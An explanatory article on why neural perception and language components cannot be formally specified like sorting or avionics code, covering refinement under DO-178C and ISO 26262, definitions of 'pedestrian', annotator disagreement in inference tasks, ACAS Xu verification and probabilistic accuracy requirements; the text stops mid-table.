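# The difficulty of formally specifying what vision and language models must do

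## What a requirement is and how software is checked against one

A formal specification states, in a language with exact meaning, what a piece of software must do. Engineers use formal specifications to prove programs correct, design tests and convince regulators that software is fit to control an aircraft or a car. Neural networks that take in images or text are hard to specify this way because nobody can write down in full which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, or which sentences answer a question well. Developers usually settle for a measured success rate instead. Researchers in driving and aviation have studied the difficulty most closely, because failures there can kill people and both industries already had strict rules for checking software.

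### Sorting, a requirement that fits in two lines

A *requirement* is a statement of what a component or system must do. A *component* is a part of a larger system that has its own inputs and outputs. Most requirements start as ordinary sentences, such as "put this list of numbers in order". A *formal specification* is a requirement exact enough that anyone can judge any input-output pair against it. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) defines it as "a precise, mathematical statement of what the system is supposed to do".

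For sorting, the specification has a *precondition*, which fixes the inputs that the requirement covers, and a *postcondition*, which the output must then meet. The precondition is that the input is a finite list of numbers. The postcondition on the output b₁, b₂, …, bₙ has two parts:

- b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ;
- every number occurs in the output exactly as often as in the input.

A useless program can satisfy either part of the sorting requirement alone. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the first part, because its output is in order, and a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies the second, because its output contains the same items. Together, the two parts determine exactly one correct output for each of infinitely many lists, and the programmer is free to choose the method.

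A specification with only one of the two parts is a *partial specification*, which rules out some wrong outputs without determining the right one. Partial specifications can still be useful. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) gives one for driving software: if a vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres, the software shall not accelerate. The rule is deliberately weaker than the Virginia law against following too closely. Ten metres is closer than the usual two-to-four-second rules of thumb allow, and the rule doesn't require the car to brake. Any car that breaks the rule therefore also breaks the law, but a car could follow the rule and still break the law.

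*Verification* is checking that software meets its specification, either by testing or by proof. In testing, engineers run the program on chosen inputs, and an *oracle* decides whether each output is correct. For sorting, the oracle is a few lines of code that check the two parts of the postcondition. A proof covers all inputs at once. In the standard set-up that Seshia and colleagues describe, a verification tool needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to prove. It returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no.

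*Validation* is checking that the specification is the right one. Suppose a hospital wants its most urgent patients first, but the specification says to sort urgency scores from lowest to highest. Software that does this passes verification and fails validation. Holloway and Graydon (2018) point out in *Explicate '78* that aviation software might satisfy its stated requirements perfectly and still fail at its intended function if those requirements misrepresent what the aircraft needs.

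### From requirement to code

Engineers usually get from a requirement to code in several steps, replacing the requirement with more detailed ones that together guarantee it. This is called *refinement*. Merge sort, for example, cuts a list of numbers into two shorter lists, sorts each in the same way and merges the results. The cutting step must keep every number and produce two shorter lists. The merging step, given two ordered lists, must return one ordered list with all their numbers. If both steps meet their requirements, the program sorts every list, because lists of length zero or one are already in order and every longer list reduces to shorter ones. A programmer can write and test the merging step without seeing the rest, and if the program fails, the fault is in a step that didn't meet its own requirement.

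DO-178C, the guidance for software on commercial aircraft, applies this idea at scale. The industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed it in 2011. In its guidance document *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European aviation regulator EASA accepts following the DO-178 guidance as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets the airworthiness rules.

*System requirements* set out what a function of the aircraft must do. Developers use them to derive *high-level requirements* for the software as a whole, then derive *low-level requirements* from the high-level ones. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski describes high-level requirements as the intended behaviour of the software at its boundary with the system. Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly.

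An invented example shows the steps:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Warn the crew if the aircraft comes in to land with its wheels up. |
| High-level requirement | When height is below 800 feet and any wheel is not locked down, switch on the warning within half a second. |
| Low-level requirement | Every tenth of a second, read the height and the three lock signals. If the condition holds on two readings in a row, set the warning output to 1. |
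| Code | A loop, a comparison and a counter. |
| Test | Simulate a descent through 800 feet with one wheel unlocked, and time the warning. |

A reviewer can check each row against the one above it. For instance, two readings take at most two tenths of a second, which leaves time to spare within the half second. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument implicit in DO-178C and found that it centers on the same relation, in which each level must satisfactorily refine the level above.

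Developers must show more of this when a failure could do more harm. DO-178C sorts software into levels from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) counts 71 objectives for Level A. Developers must show low-level requirements for Levels A through C, but not for Level D.

The links between levels must run in both directions, which engineers call *bidirectional traceability*. Rushby says the purpose is to ensure that the lower level leaves nothing out and adds nothing extraneous. Tracing the links downward exposes missing functions, and tracing them upward exposes pieces of design or code with no requirement behind them, which *SWE-052*, a page of NASA's software engineering handbook, calls "orphan" elements. Suppose the code in the example also silenced the warning whenever the flaps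 were up. No requirement mentions flaps, so no test based on the requirements would target that behaviour, and only the upward trace would be sure to reveal it. According to Zietsman's *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), such code counts as a certification finding even if it works correctly.

Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for automotive electronics and software, engineers first list hazards, such as following another vehicle too closely, and rate their risk (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*). For each hazard they set a *safety goal*, which they refine into functional requirements, then technical requirements, and finally hardware and software requirements. The work then follows a "V". On the left side, engineers check each stage of design against the stage before it, and on the right side they test the finished parts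 and then the assembled whole. The result is a *safety case*, a documented argument through which a reader can trace the software back to the hazards it has to avoid. Salay and Czarnecki stress that the left side of the V assumes the safety requirements of each component are completely specified, an assumption aviation shares.

The approach has a strong record. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178. Rushby (2015) agrees, but adds that investigators traced some incidents to faulty requirements for systems built in software. He also warns that the record may be a poor guide for new kinds of system. Learned components are clearly one such kind.

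### Two components that learn from examples

Two such components serve as examples from here on. One is a pedestrian detector. It takes an image from a camera on a car's windscreen and returns the places where it finds people, and the car's planning and braking software acts on the result. The other is a model that reads or writes text. When it reads, it might take in a message and return a label such as "threat" or "no threat". When it writes, it is a language model, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) defines as a probability distribution over sequences of *tokens*, meaning words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

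p(t₁, …, tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The software writes by picking one token at a time from these distributions. If it picks at random, it can give different answers to the same question on different runs.

Both components get their behaviour from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations, and its behaviour depends on numbers called *weights*, which may number in the millions or billions. For the detector, people first mark the pedestrians in a large collection of images. A training algorithm then repeatedly runs the network on these images, measures how far its outputs are from the marks, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. Mozumder and colleagues describe the aim as approximating an unknown target function, of which the labelled pairs are examples. A language model starts its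 training in much the same way, except that ordinary text supplies the labels, since the right answer at each point is the token that came next. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) calls this an inductive method, which goes from data to behaviour, and contrasts it with the deductive method of going from requirement to code.

Salay and Czarnecki reject treating the labelled examples as the specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set is necessarily incomplete and may not be representative. The two-line postcondition determines what a program should do with any list, but a table of a million correctly sorted lists doesn't determine what it should do with a list outside the table.

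The examples are also very few compared with the possible inputs. The driving images that Mozumder and colleagues use are 900 pixels wide and 256 high, with three colour values per pixel. Each image therefore consists of 900 × 256 × 3 = 691,200 numbers, which is why the input is called *high-dimensional*. If each number can take 256 levels, there are 256^691,200 possible images, or roughly 10^1,660,000. Nearly all of them look like coloured static, so drawing values at random would practically never produce a street scene. Similarly, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,700 sequences of 1,000 tokens, most of them gibberish.

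A task can have too many possible inputs to check one by one and still have an exact specification. There are about 10^9,600,000 lists of a million 32-bit integers, far more than there are images of this kind, and the two-line postcondition for sorting covers all of them. This works because a short, exact rule separates right outputs from wrong ones, but nobody has found such a rule for "contains a pedestrian".

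### The two claims and what rests on them

The first claim is that the requirement on such a component comes only as a probability. In place of "for every input, the output shall be correct", engineers write a *probabilistic requirement*:

Pr(output is acceptable) ≥ p, for inputs drawn from D

Here D is the *input distribution*, or how often each kind of input occurs where the component is used. Kuwajima and colleagues sketch an example for a component that tells pedestrians from vehicles. Fine days make up 40 percent of the assumed conditions, and on those days the component must correctly classify 90 percent of pedestrians and 80 percent of vehicles. They offer this as an improvement on common practice, in which developers split the data they have into training and test sets without stating what conditions the data should represent.

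The second claim is that nobody can break this requirement down into requirements for the network's parts, the way the sorting requirement was broken down into cutting and merging. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to map weight values to specific functions of the network. In the case study *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), the trained network itself took the place of the low-level requirements. Because no layer has its own requirement, engineers cannot trace a detector's failure to see a pedestrian to a layer that violated one.

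Both claims have limits, since engineers can state and prove some exact properties of networks and can divide a driving system into several components with a success rate for each. But where the claims hold, they affect every method of checking described above. A proof needs an exact property. Testing needs an oracle. It also cannot replace a missing proof because, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes, no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour over an input space this large. Certification needs a trace from hazard to code, and standards bodies are still adapting their rules to components that lack one.

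Salay and Czarnecki assessed which of the verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends for cars would still apply to a component with no specification. Giving double weight to the highly recommended methods, they found that about half would, on the generous assumption that engineers could read and understand the component's inner workings.

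## Why correct output cannot be defined over pixels or words

A specification for the pedestrian detector would need a rule that picks out the arrays of pixels showing a pedestrian. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, say it is impossible to state such a rule formally. Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, call a formal specification "extremely difficult, if not impossible" for perception in general, in which they include recognising objects and holding a conversation. Neither paper proves that no rule exists, so the case rests on what goes wrong when people try to write one.

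### Defining a pedestrian

In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a working group drawn largely from aerospace, car and rail companies first looks to the dictionary to define a pedestrian. Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot", leaves out wheelchair users, so the group tries "person" instead. The dictionary explains "person" as "human", which is no easier to find in an image. Each step replaces a word with a supposedly simpler one, but the chain never reaches a word that needs no explanation.

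"Person" is also too broad, since it covers the drivers of other cars and people looking out of upstairs windows. Adding "outside a vehicle and near the road" excludes them, but raises new questions about a child in a pushchair, a cyclist waiting at a light with one foot on the ground, and a mechanic leaning into an engine. Engineers can make a rule for any of these cases, but they have no way of knowing when the list is complete.

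A full definition of "pedestrian" would be a condition that is both *necessary* (every pedestrian meets it) and *sufficient* (everything that meets it is a pedestrian). Salay and Czarnecki's sufficient condition is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing up. Their necessary condition is being less than 8 feet tall. They add that both hold only with high likelihood. For example, a shop mannequin meets the sufficient condition, and a street performer on stilts fails the necessary one. The two conditions leave undecided anything under 8 feet tall that doesn't meet the sufficient one, including wheelchair users, people half hidden by parked cars, dogs and litter bins. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules only partly capture human categories like this one, and that examples are needed for the rest.

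### From words to pixels

Salay and Czarnecki also write their sufficient condition in formal logic, where I is the image, ∧ means "and", and ∃ means "there exist":

Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I · Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

This formula looks as exact as the postcondition for sorting. It is slightly weaker than the English sentence because it omits the standing posture and doesn't list the head among the connected parts, so a statue whose head lies on the ground beside it would pass. Those gaps are easy to close, but it is harder to determine whether the formula is true of a given image.

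The detector receives 691,200 numbers. To evaluate Leg(l), a program would have to decide whether a group of pixels l shows a leg. In the sorting postcondition, b₁ ≤ b₂ compares two numbers in the output, but no known comparison of colour values can determine whether pixels show a leg. A leg can be bare or in jeans, lit by the sun or by headlights, twenty pixels tall or two hundred, and a fence post can have nearly the same pixel values. So "leg" needs its own definition, and so do "torso", "arm" and "head". Salay and Czarnecki call this the *grounding problem*. The formula defines a concept that nobody can specify using other concepts that nobody can specify either, and none of them is connected to the numbers in the image.

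Engineers could train a network to recognise legs and use it to evaluate Leg(l). The formula would then give a definite answer for every image, but the answer would be only as good as the leg network, which has no specification of its own. Salay and Czarnecki suggest a compromise, the *deformable part model*, which represents a body as an adjustable arrangement of parts and fits it to the image. People can read and criticise such a model, and researchers have used it to detect pedestrians, but part of its content still comes from training examples.

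Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) point out in *CAMUS* that defining a pedestrian detector's correct output over pixels is circular. Anyone who could extract the number and location of pedestrians from any image without error would already have solved the problem the network is meant to solve. Checking that a list is sorted is much easier than sorting it, but checking a pedestrian detector's output from the pixels alone requires detecting the pedestrians.

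A trained detector is, in one sense, an exact rule over pixels, because it assigns a definite output to every possible pixel array. But it can't be the standard for judging its own output. That requires a separate rule that people can read, agree on and compare with what the detector does, and engineers don't have one.

### Which inputs the requirement covers

Even with such a rule, the specification would need a precondition. A program can check at once that its input is a finite list of numbers, but Girard-Satabin and colleagues note that nobody can describe which arrays of pixels make sense as images. They write the resulting requirement with its gaps showing:

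∀x ∈ ?, Φ?(f(x))

Here f is the network, x is an input, and Φ is the property the output should have. One question mark stands for the missing set of inputs and the other for the missing property.

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, call the missing set the *data manifold*, meaning the inputs a network will receive in operation. They argue that a specification should cover only these, since there is no reason to require particular behaviour on inputs that never occur. But the set usually has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is to draw a small region around each training image and require correct output inside all the regions. Each region contains versions of the image with slightly altered pixel values, but normally not a photograph of the same street taken a metre further on, because moving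 the camera changes many pixels by large amounts. The regions therefore leave out most of the images the detector will receive.

Engineers could instead cover every possible array of pixels, but then they would have to define a right answer for coloured static, and a failure on static would teach them nothing about how the system handles streets. If they listed only the situations that matter, they would miss those nobody thought of. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention a fatal crash in which the camera of a partly self-driving car failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. They think a person would find it hard to come up with such a test case because it requires a particular combination of surroundings and driving conditions.

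### Whether one sentence follows from another

Text raises the same difficulties. In *natural language inference*, a component takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. A program that checks a summary against its source has to perform much the same task.

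*A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) gives the guideline used in an early series of competitions, which says that a text t entails a hypothesis if "a human reading t would infer" that the hypothesis is most likely true. The survey calls this guideline somewhat informal because it relies on a common understanding of language and on background knowledge. No program can evaluate it directly, since it is defined by what a human reader would infer.

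A stricter rule would require the hypothesis to be true in every situation where the premise is true. In one example from *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the five original annotators chose entailment. Under the stricter rule, the label is neutral because the headphones might be silent. Of 100 later annotators, 93 also chose neutral.

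In another example, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with it. The 100 annotators split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral. Applying the strict rule here requires a definition of "safety" and a definition of "falling" that settles whether gliding counts, just as the formula for pedestrians required definitions of "leg" and "torso".

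The label can also depend on information that is in neither sentence. "A man is sitting on the bench" contradicts "A woman is sitting on the bench" only if both sentences are about the same person. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that annotators tend to choose neutral when it is unclear whether two sentences refer to the same thing, and that they disagree over neutral and contradiction more often than over any other pair of labels.

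The set of realistic inputs is as hard to define for text as for images. People don't always speak in grammatical sentences, so grammar can't reliably separate realistic text from gibberish. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) reproduces a premise from transcribed speech: "and uh i know what nothing is when i moved out there". Of 100 annotators, 80 said it follows that the speaker discovered what nothing was on moving there. A grammar filter strict enough to remove gibberish would probably remove this premise too, although most readers seem to make sense of it.

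### How often competent annotators disagree

If nobody can write the rule, developers can still ask a person to look at the image or read the sentences, and use their answer to decide whether the output was correct. This gives an oracle for single inputs but not a specification. It works well where people agree, as they presumably do about most pedestrians in clear view, but people often disagree about text.

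Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs from two standard datasets, SNLI and MNLI. To exclude careless annotators, they required applicants to pass a test of five easy items, which about 40 percent failed, and then a training phase. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check with a known answer, and they blocked annotators who scored below 75 percent on these checks. The remaining annotators averaged around 92 percent.

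The new majority label differed from the old one for 25 percent of the SNLI pairs and 32 percent of the MNLI pairs. These figures overstate the problem for the datasets as a whole, because Nie and colleagues chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The changes they found affect 3.8 percent of the full SNLI development set and 5.1 percent of the full MNLI development set, each of which has about 10,000 pairs.

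They also relabelled the whole development set of a third dataset, without selecting items for disagreement. For each of the 1,532 items, annotators chose which of two events better explains how one situation led to another. The majority answer differed from the original label for 10.6 percent of them. Each original label came from a single person, so some of the changes may correct one person's mistakes.

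In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) found that disagreement among annotators often persists as more people give ratings and as the amount of context varies, so they reject the view that it is mere noise. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) found similar evidence in a different task, labeling the link between two passages, such as cause or contrast, when no word like "because" marks it. It attributed only 11 percent of 300 annotations to error. Other disagreements came from missing context, ambiguity, and individual preferences between reasonable readings.

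Disagreement between annotators seems to have little to do with logical words such as "not", "most" and "only", whose effects linguists can describe exactly. A more careful logical rule would therefore probably settle few of the disputes. Choi tested how much such words matter on the sentence pairs that Nie and colleagues had relabelled, and found that formal structure explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement. In one pair, the premise is that tourist offices can be very helpful and the hypothesis is that some are very unhelpful. The hypothesis contains none of these logical words, but annotators still split 25, 49 and 26 between entailment, neutral and contradiction. Choi tested only pairs already selected for low agreement, but those are the ones that a better rule would need to settle.

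*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes rewriting an ambiguous pair into several unambiguous versions and labeling each one. This would help when the ambiguity is in the wording, but a deployed component would still have to respond to the original sentence.

When annotators split evenly, requiring a model to give *the* correct label has no clear meaning. Nie and colleagues propose comparing the model's output with the whole distribution of human answers instead. They found that the leading models of 2020 were nearly perfect on the pairs where people agreed most and barely better than guessing where people agreed least. A single accuracy figure for the whole dataset hides this difference and counts as errors some answers that many competent people would also give.

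### ACAS Xu, a network with exact requirements

Some neural networks do have exact requirements. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a table that scores each possible piece of advice in each situation. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 networks to approximate it in under 3 megabytes.

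Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advice and the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has 300 neurons and returns five scores, one each for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

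Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten exact properties for these networks and built a tool to prove or refute them. One property concerns an intruder straight ahead and closing. Distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

- Precondition: distance between 1,500 and 1,800; angle to the intruder between −0.06 and 0.06; relative heading at least 3.10; own speed at least 980; intruder speed at least 960.
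- Postcondition: "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Anyone can check both parts by comparing numbers. The precondition covers infinitely many inputs, and the tool proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applied. Six of the other nine properties also held wherever the tool finished, although for one of them it timed out on 4 of the 45 networks. It timed out entirely on another property and found violations of the remaining two. For one of these, a network disagreed with the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain it. For the other, 35 networks broke a rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The requirement was wrong, and its exact wording made it possible to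 find the mistake.

These ten properties are partial specifications, so proving them leaves most of the advice unchecked. ACAS Xu also has a complete reference, its lookup table. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes it as five tables, one for each possible previous advice, each covering 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 situations. The paper compares one network per table with the correct entries. The networks matched the table 92 to 99 percent of the time where it gave "clear of conflict", but only 57 to 70 percent of the time where it called for a turn.

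A mismatch isn't always dangerous, since advising a weak left turn instead of a strong one counts as one. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that its compressed versions performed as well as the table in simulation. Still, Boniol and colleagues could measure the gap at every point in the table without human annotators. They then compressed the tables into a structure of yes-or-no tests that reproduces the advice exactly, which shows that a task with a complete reference may not need a neural network.

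ACAS Xu differs from a pedestrian detector in three ways at once. It has fewer inputs and a smaller network, and its inputs are physical quantities with a known meaning. Two other tasks help to tell these differences apart:

| Task | Numbers in the input | Size of network | Exact statement of correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting a million integers | 1,000,000 | No network | Yes, in two lines |
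| ACAS Xu | 5 per network | 300 neurons | Yes, from a table |
| Estimating distance to a lane marking | 256 | 64 neurons | Only with the help of a second trained network |
| Detecting pedestrians | 691,200 | Up to millions of weights or more | None known |

The lane-marking network from Serrano and colleagues estimates a car's distance from the line from a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels, with a permitted error of 0.25 metres. It has fewer neurons than an ACAS Xu network, but its 256 input pixel values don't include the true distance that the estimate should match. They therefore trained a second network to generate the image for any given distance and angle, and checked the first network on those images. A painted line is simple enough that an engineer might have used camera geometry instead, but either way the definition of correct output has to come from outside the pixels.

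The gap between what the input numbers measure and what the requirement is about prevents an exact specification. Sorting has an exact specification even for long inputs, while the lane-marking network lacks one even though it is small. Longer inputs and larger networks do make proofs harder. Even for ACAS Xu, one property took about 110 hours of computing across 41 networks. Faster computers can help with that, but they can't supply a missing definition. ACAS Xu avoids the gap because, as Girard-Satabin and colleagues note, it receives the intruder's position directly from sensors and communications. If it had to find the intruder in a camera image, it would face the same problem as the pedestrian detector.

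### Vague requirements in ordinary software

Delseny and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary software also begins with vague requirements. They say that any definition outside mathematics has the ambiguity they found in "pedestrian", and they add in a footnote that the dictionary definition may have been the wrong requirement. They consider the problem worst when the concept in the requirement is far removed from the data the system receives, as a "human" is from an image or an "opinion" is from a piece of text.

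This concession means that incomplete requirements do not by themselves set neural networks apart. In the landing-gear example, "comes in to land" is also vague, but an engineer could replace it with "height is below 800 feet", a condition on a number that the software receives. The threshold might be a poor choice, but everyone can then tell whether the software obeys it. In ordinary development, programmers have to take this step because they can't write the comparison without choosing a number. Training, however, produces a working pedestrian detector without anyone taking this step.

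Delseny and colleagues treat the training data as part of the specification, and say that in some cases data may be the only way to specify the intended function. Salay and Czarnecki reject a training set as a substitute for a specification because, they argue, it can never be complete. The two positions still overlap, since Delseny and colleagues want the data to meet the same standards as any other requirement, including completeness.

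### Detecting obstacles instead of pedestrians

Engineers can sometimes avoid an undefinable word like "pedestrian" by choosing a different requirement. Salay and Czarnecki compare "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" with "detect obstacles within 10 meters". They argue that engineers could specify the second precisely and program it in the ordinary way, using laser and radar sensors. The second requirement is also stronger, because a system that detects every obstacle detects every pedestrian. It is therefore enough if the purpose is to avoid hitting anyone.

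The word "obstacle" also needs an exact definition. A drifting plastic bag reflects a laser beam, but most drivers would rather not brake hard for one. Engineers can define an obstacle as anything above a certain size that the sensors detect, if they accept some needless braking. The requirement then concerns measured distances, as with ACAS Xu, instead of the content of an image.

For needs like this one, developers can specify the component. Salay and Czarnecki say that before using machine learning for a safety requirement, developers should assess whether ordinary programming would do, and use it if so. When a component has some requirements that suit ordinary programming and others that need machine learning, they recommend considering a split into a programmed part and a learned part.

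The substitution fails when the system has to treat pedestrians differently from other obstacles. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a car that can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which is the pedestrian. In more ordinary driving, a car can pass a lamp post at the kerb without slowing down, but it should be ready to brake for a child standing in the same place.

The method also needs a definable category that contains everything in the undefinable one without being too large to be useful. For pedestrians, that category is solid bodies that sensors can detect. For the component that labels messages as threats, a list of violent words is too narrow because it would miss "I know which school your children go to". A category broad enough to guarantee including every threat would include nearly every message.

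## How the requirement becomes a probability

A requirement for a pedestrian detector may begin as a statement about every case. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents SMIRK, an emergency braking system that researchers built and ran in a driving simulator. When the radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network uses the camera image to decide whether it is a pedestrian. One requirement is that this component must identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios". The performance requirements under it are weaker, at 93 percent accuracy within 80 metres and at most 7 percent of pedestrians missed within 50 metres. No known detector finds every pedestrian, so the developers had to decide how many misses to accept.

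### The formula and its parts

With the oracle and the tolerated failure rate written in, the probabilistic requirement on a component f is:

Pr over x ∼ D [ O(x, f(x)) = accept ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here x is an input drawn at random from the distribution D, O is the oracle, and δ (delta) is the failure rate the developers tolerate. For SMIRK's missed pedestrians, δ is 0.07. The oracle often has its own threshold for how close an output must be to the right answer.

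Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, write the same quantity as a failure rate:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here I(x) is 1 if the component misclassifies x and 0 if it doesn't, and Op is the *operational profile*, their name for D. The integral adds up the probability of the inputs the component misclassifies, and the requirement is λ ≤ δ.

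Someone has to choose D, and Kuwajima and colleagues want the parties to a contract to do so by specifying the test data at the start of development, instead of settling for whatever data the developers happen to have. In SMIRK, the number of false reports allowed depends heavily on D. The component may report at most one false pedestrian per thousand images, counting only images taken when the radar has found something on a collision course. If the limit applied to all images, at ten a second, it would allow a false report every 100 seconds. Images that follow a radar detection are far less common, so the limit allows far fewer false reports. The developers also restricted D to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

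The oracle is easy to supply in a simulator, which records where each pedestrian is. For photographs and text, developers rely on human labels or on another model, and both are sometimes wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on a set of 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the tasks, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. The same agents were clearly more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set.

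If developers don't set the oracle's threshold, nobody can check the requirement. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026) tested language-model agents that build mathematical models of physical systems. The basic tasks stated the measurement noise and asked the agents to report their errors, but didn't say how closely a model had to fit. The most common failure arose in these tasks, where agents delivered models that fitted even their own fitting data too poorly.

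δ is the hardest part to justify. Dong and colleagues start from the harm. Engineers list what can go wrong in the whole system and decide how often each harm is tolerable. They then work backwards through a *fault tree*, a diagram of the component failures that combine to cause the harm, to find a tolerable rate for each component. For the tolerable level of harm, they look to existing safety rules, such as the French requirement that a new railway system be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For many learned systems, they consider average human performance a promising benchmark. *Understanding and Modeling AI-Intensive System Development* (2021) similarly suggests measuring how accurately a group of doctors diagnoses patients and requiring a model to do no worse than their average.

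Many developers choose the required figure less carefully. SMIRK's 93 percent came from an example in a guidance document, though the developers then checked that it suited their system. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a classifier that must recognise critical cases in more than one language. Its developers required it to catch 91 percent of these cases, but admit that they had no source or derivation for the number, which they had inherited from a document written before anyone had measured anything. In the talk abstract *Origins of RE for AI*, the requirements researcher Daniel Berry reports that developers could name the measures they used but not the values that would count as correct. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), the EU's AI Act doesn't set these values either. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves open how to choose it.

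The choice often falls to the people who train the model. Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues surveyed 188 practitioners for *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023). About 56 percent said project leaders handled requirements and 55 percent named data scientists, but only 11 percent named requirements engineers. About 17 percent said nobody wrote the requirements down.

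### Where the chance comes from

A trained classifier normally does the same arithmetic and returns the same label each time it receives the same image, so its probability of failure on any single image is either 0 or 1. If it misses a man in a dark coat at dusk, it will miss him every time it receives that exact image. The 93 percent therefore depends on which images the classifier receives. Dong and colleagues interpret the failure rate as the share of failures in an endless sequence of independently drawn inputs.

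Real inputs often aren't independent. Consecutive video frames look almost the same, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss them in the next. SMIRK therefore has a separate requirement for sequences: in 99 percent of runs of five consecutive images, the detector must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image. If misses occurred independently in 7 percent of images, about 96 percent of runs would pass. If every miss lasted for a whole run, 93 percent would pass. Both figures are below 99 percent, so a detector that meets the limit for single images can still fail the one for sequences.

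A text generator that picks its tokens at random adds chance of its own. Let s(x) be the probability that its answer to question x is acceptable. The requirement then applies to the average of s(x) over D, and very different models can have the same average. Take two invented models:

- Model A answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly every time, and the other 10 incorrectly every time.
- Model B has a 90 percent chance of answering each of the 100 questions correctly.

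Model A always answers the same 90 percent of questions correctly and the rest incorrectly, while Model B has an independent 90 percent chance of being right each time it answers any question. Both meet a 90 percent requirement. If someone asks every question four times, Model A gets all four answers right on 90 percent of the questions, but Model B does so on only 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. Users of Model B can ask a question several times and take the most common answer. Repetition doesn't help users of Model A, but they can learn which questions to avoid.

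Developers can remove the deliberate randomness by always taking the most probable token, a setting called *temperature zero*. Rabanser and colleagues used it wherever a model allowed it and ran each task five times. The agents still succeeded on some runs of the same task and failed on others. Possible causes include rounding differences that depend on how busy the server is. To measure consistency, the researchers averaged (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. Model A would score 1 and Model B 0.64.

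### One model under two mixes of conditions

Kuwajima and colleagues write the mix of conditions into the requirement. Besides 40 percent fine days, their sketch for telling pedestrians from vehicles assumes 30 percent fine nights, 20 percent rainy days and 10 percent rainy nights. Each condition has its own *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the component gives each label to each kind of object. These are the target values for fine weather:

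| Condition | Actual object | Labelled "pedestrian" | Labelled "vehicle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | Pedestrian | 90% | 10% |
| Fine day | Vehicle | 20% | 80% |
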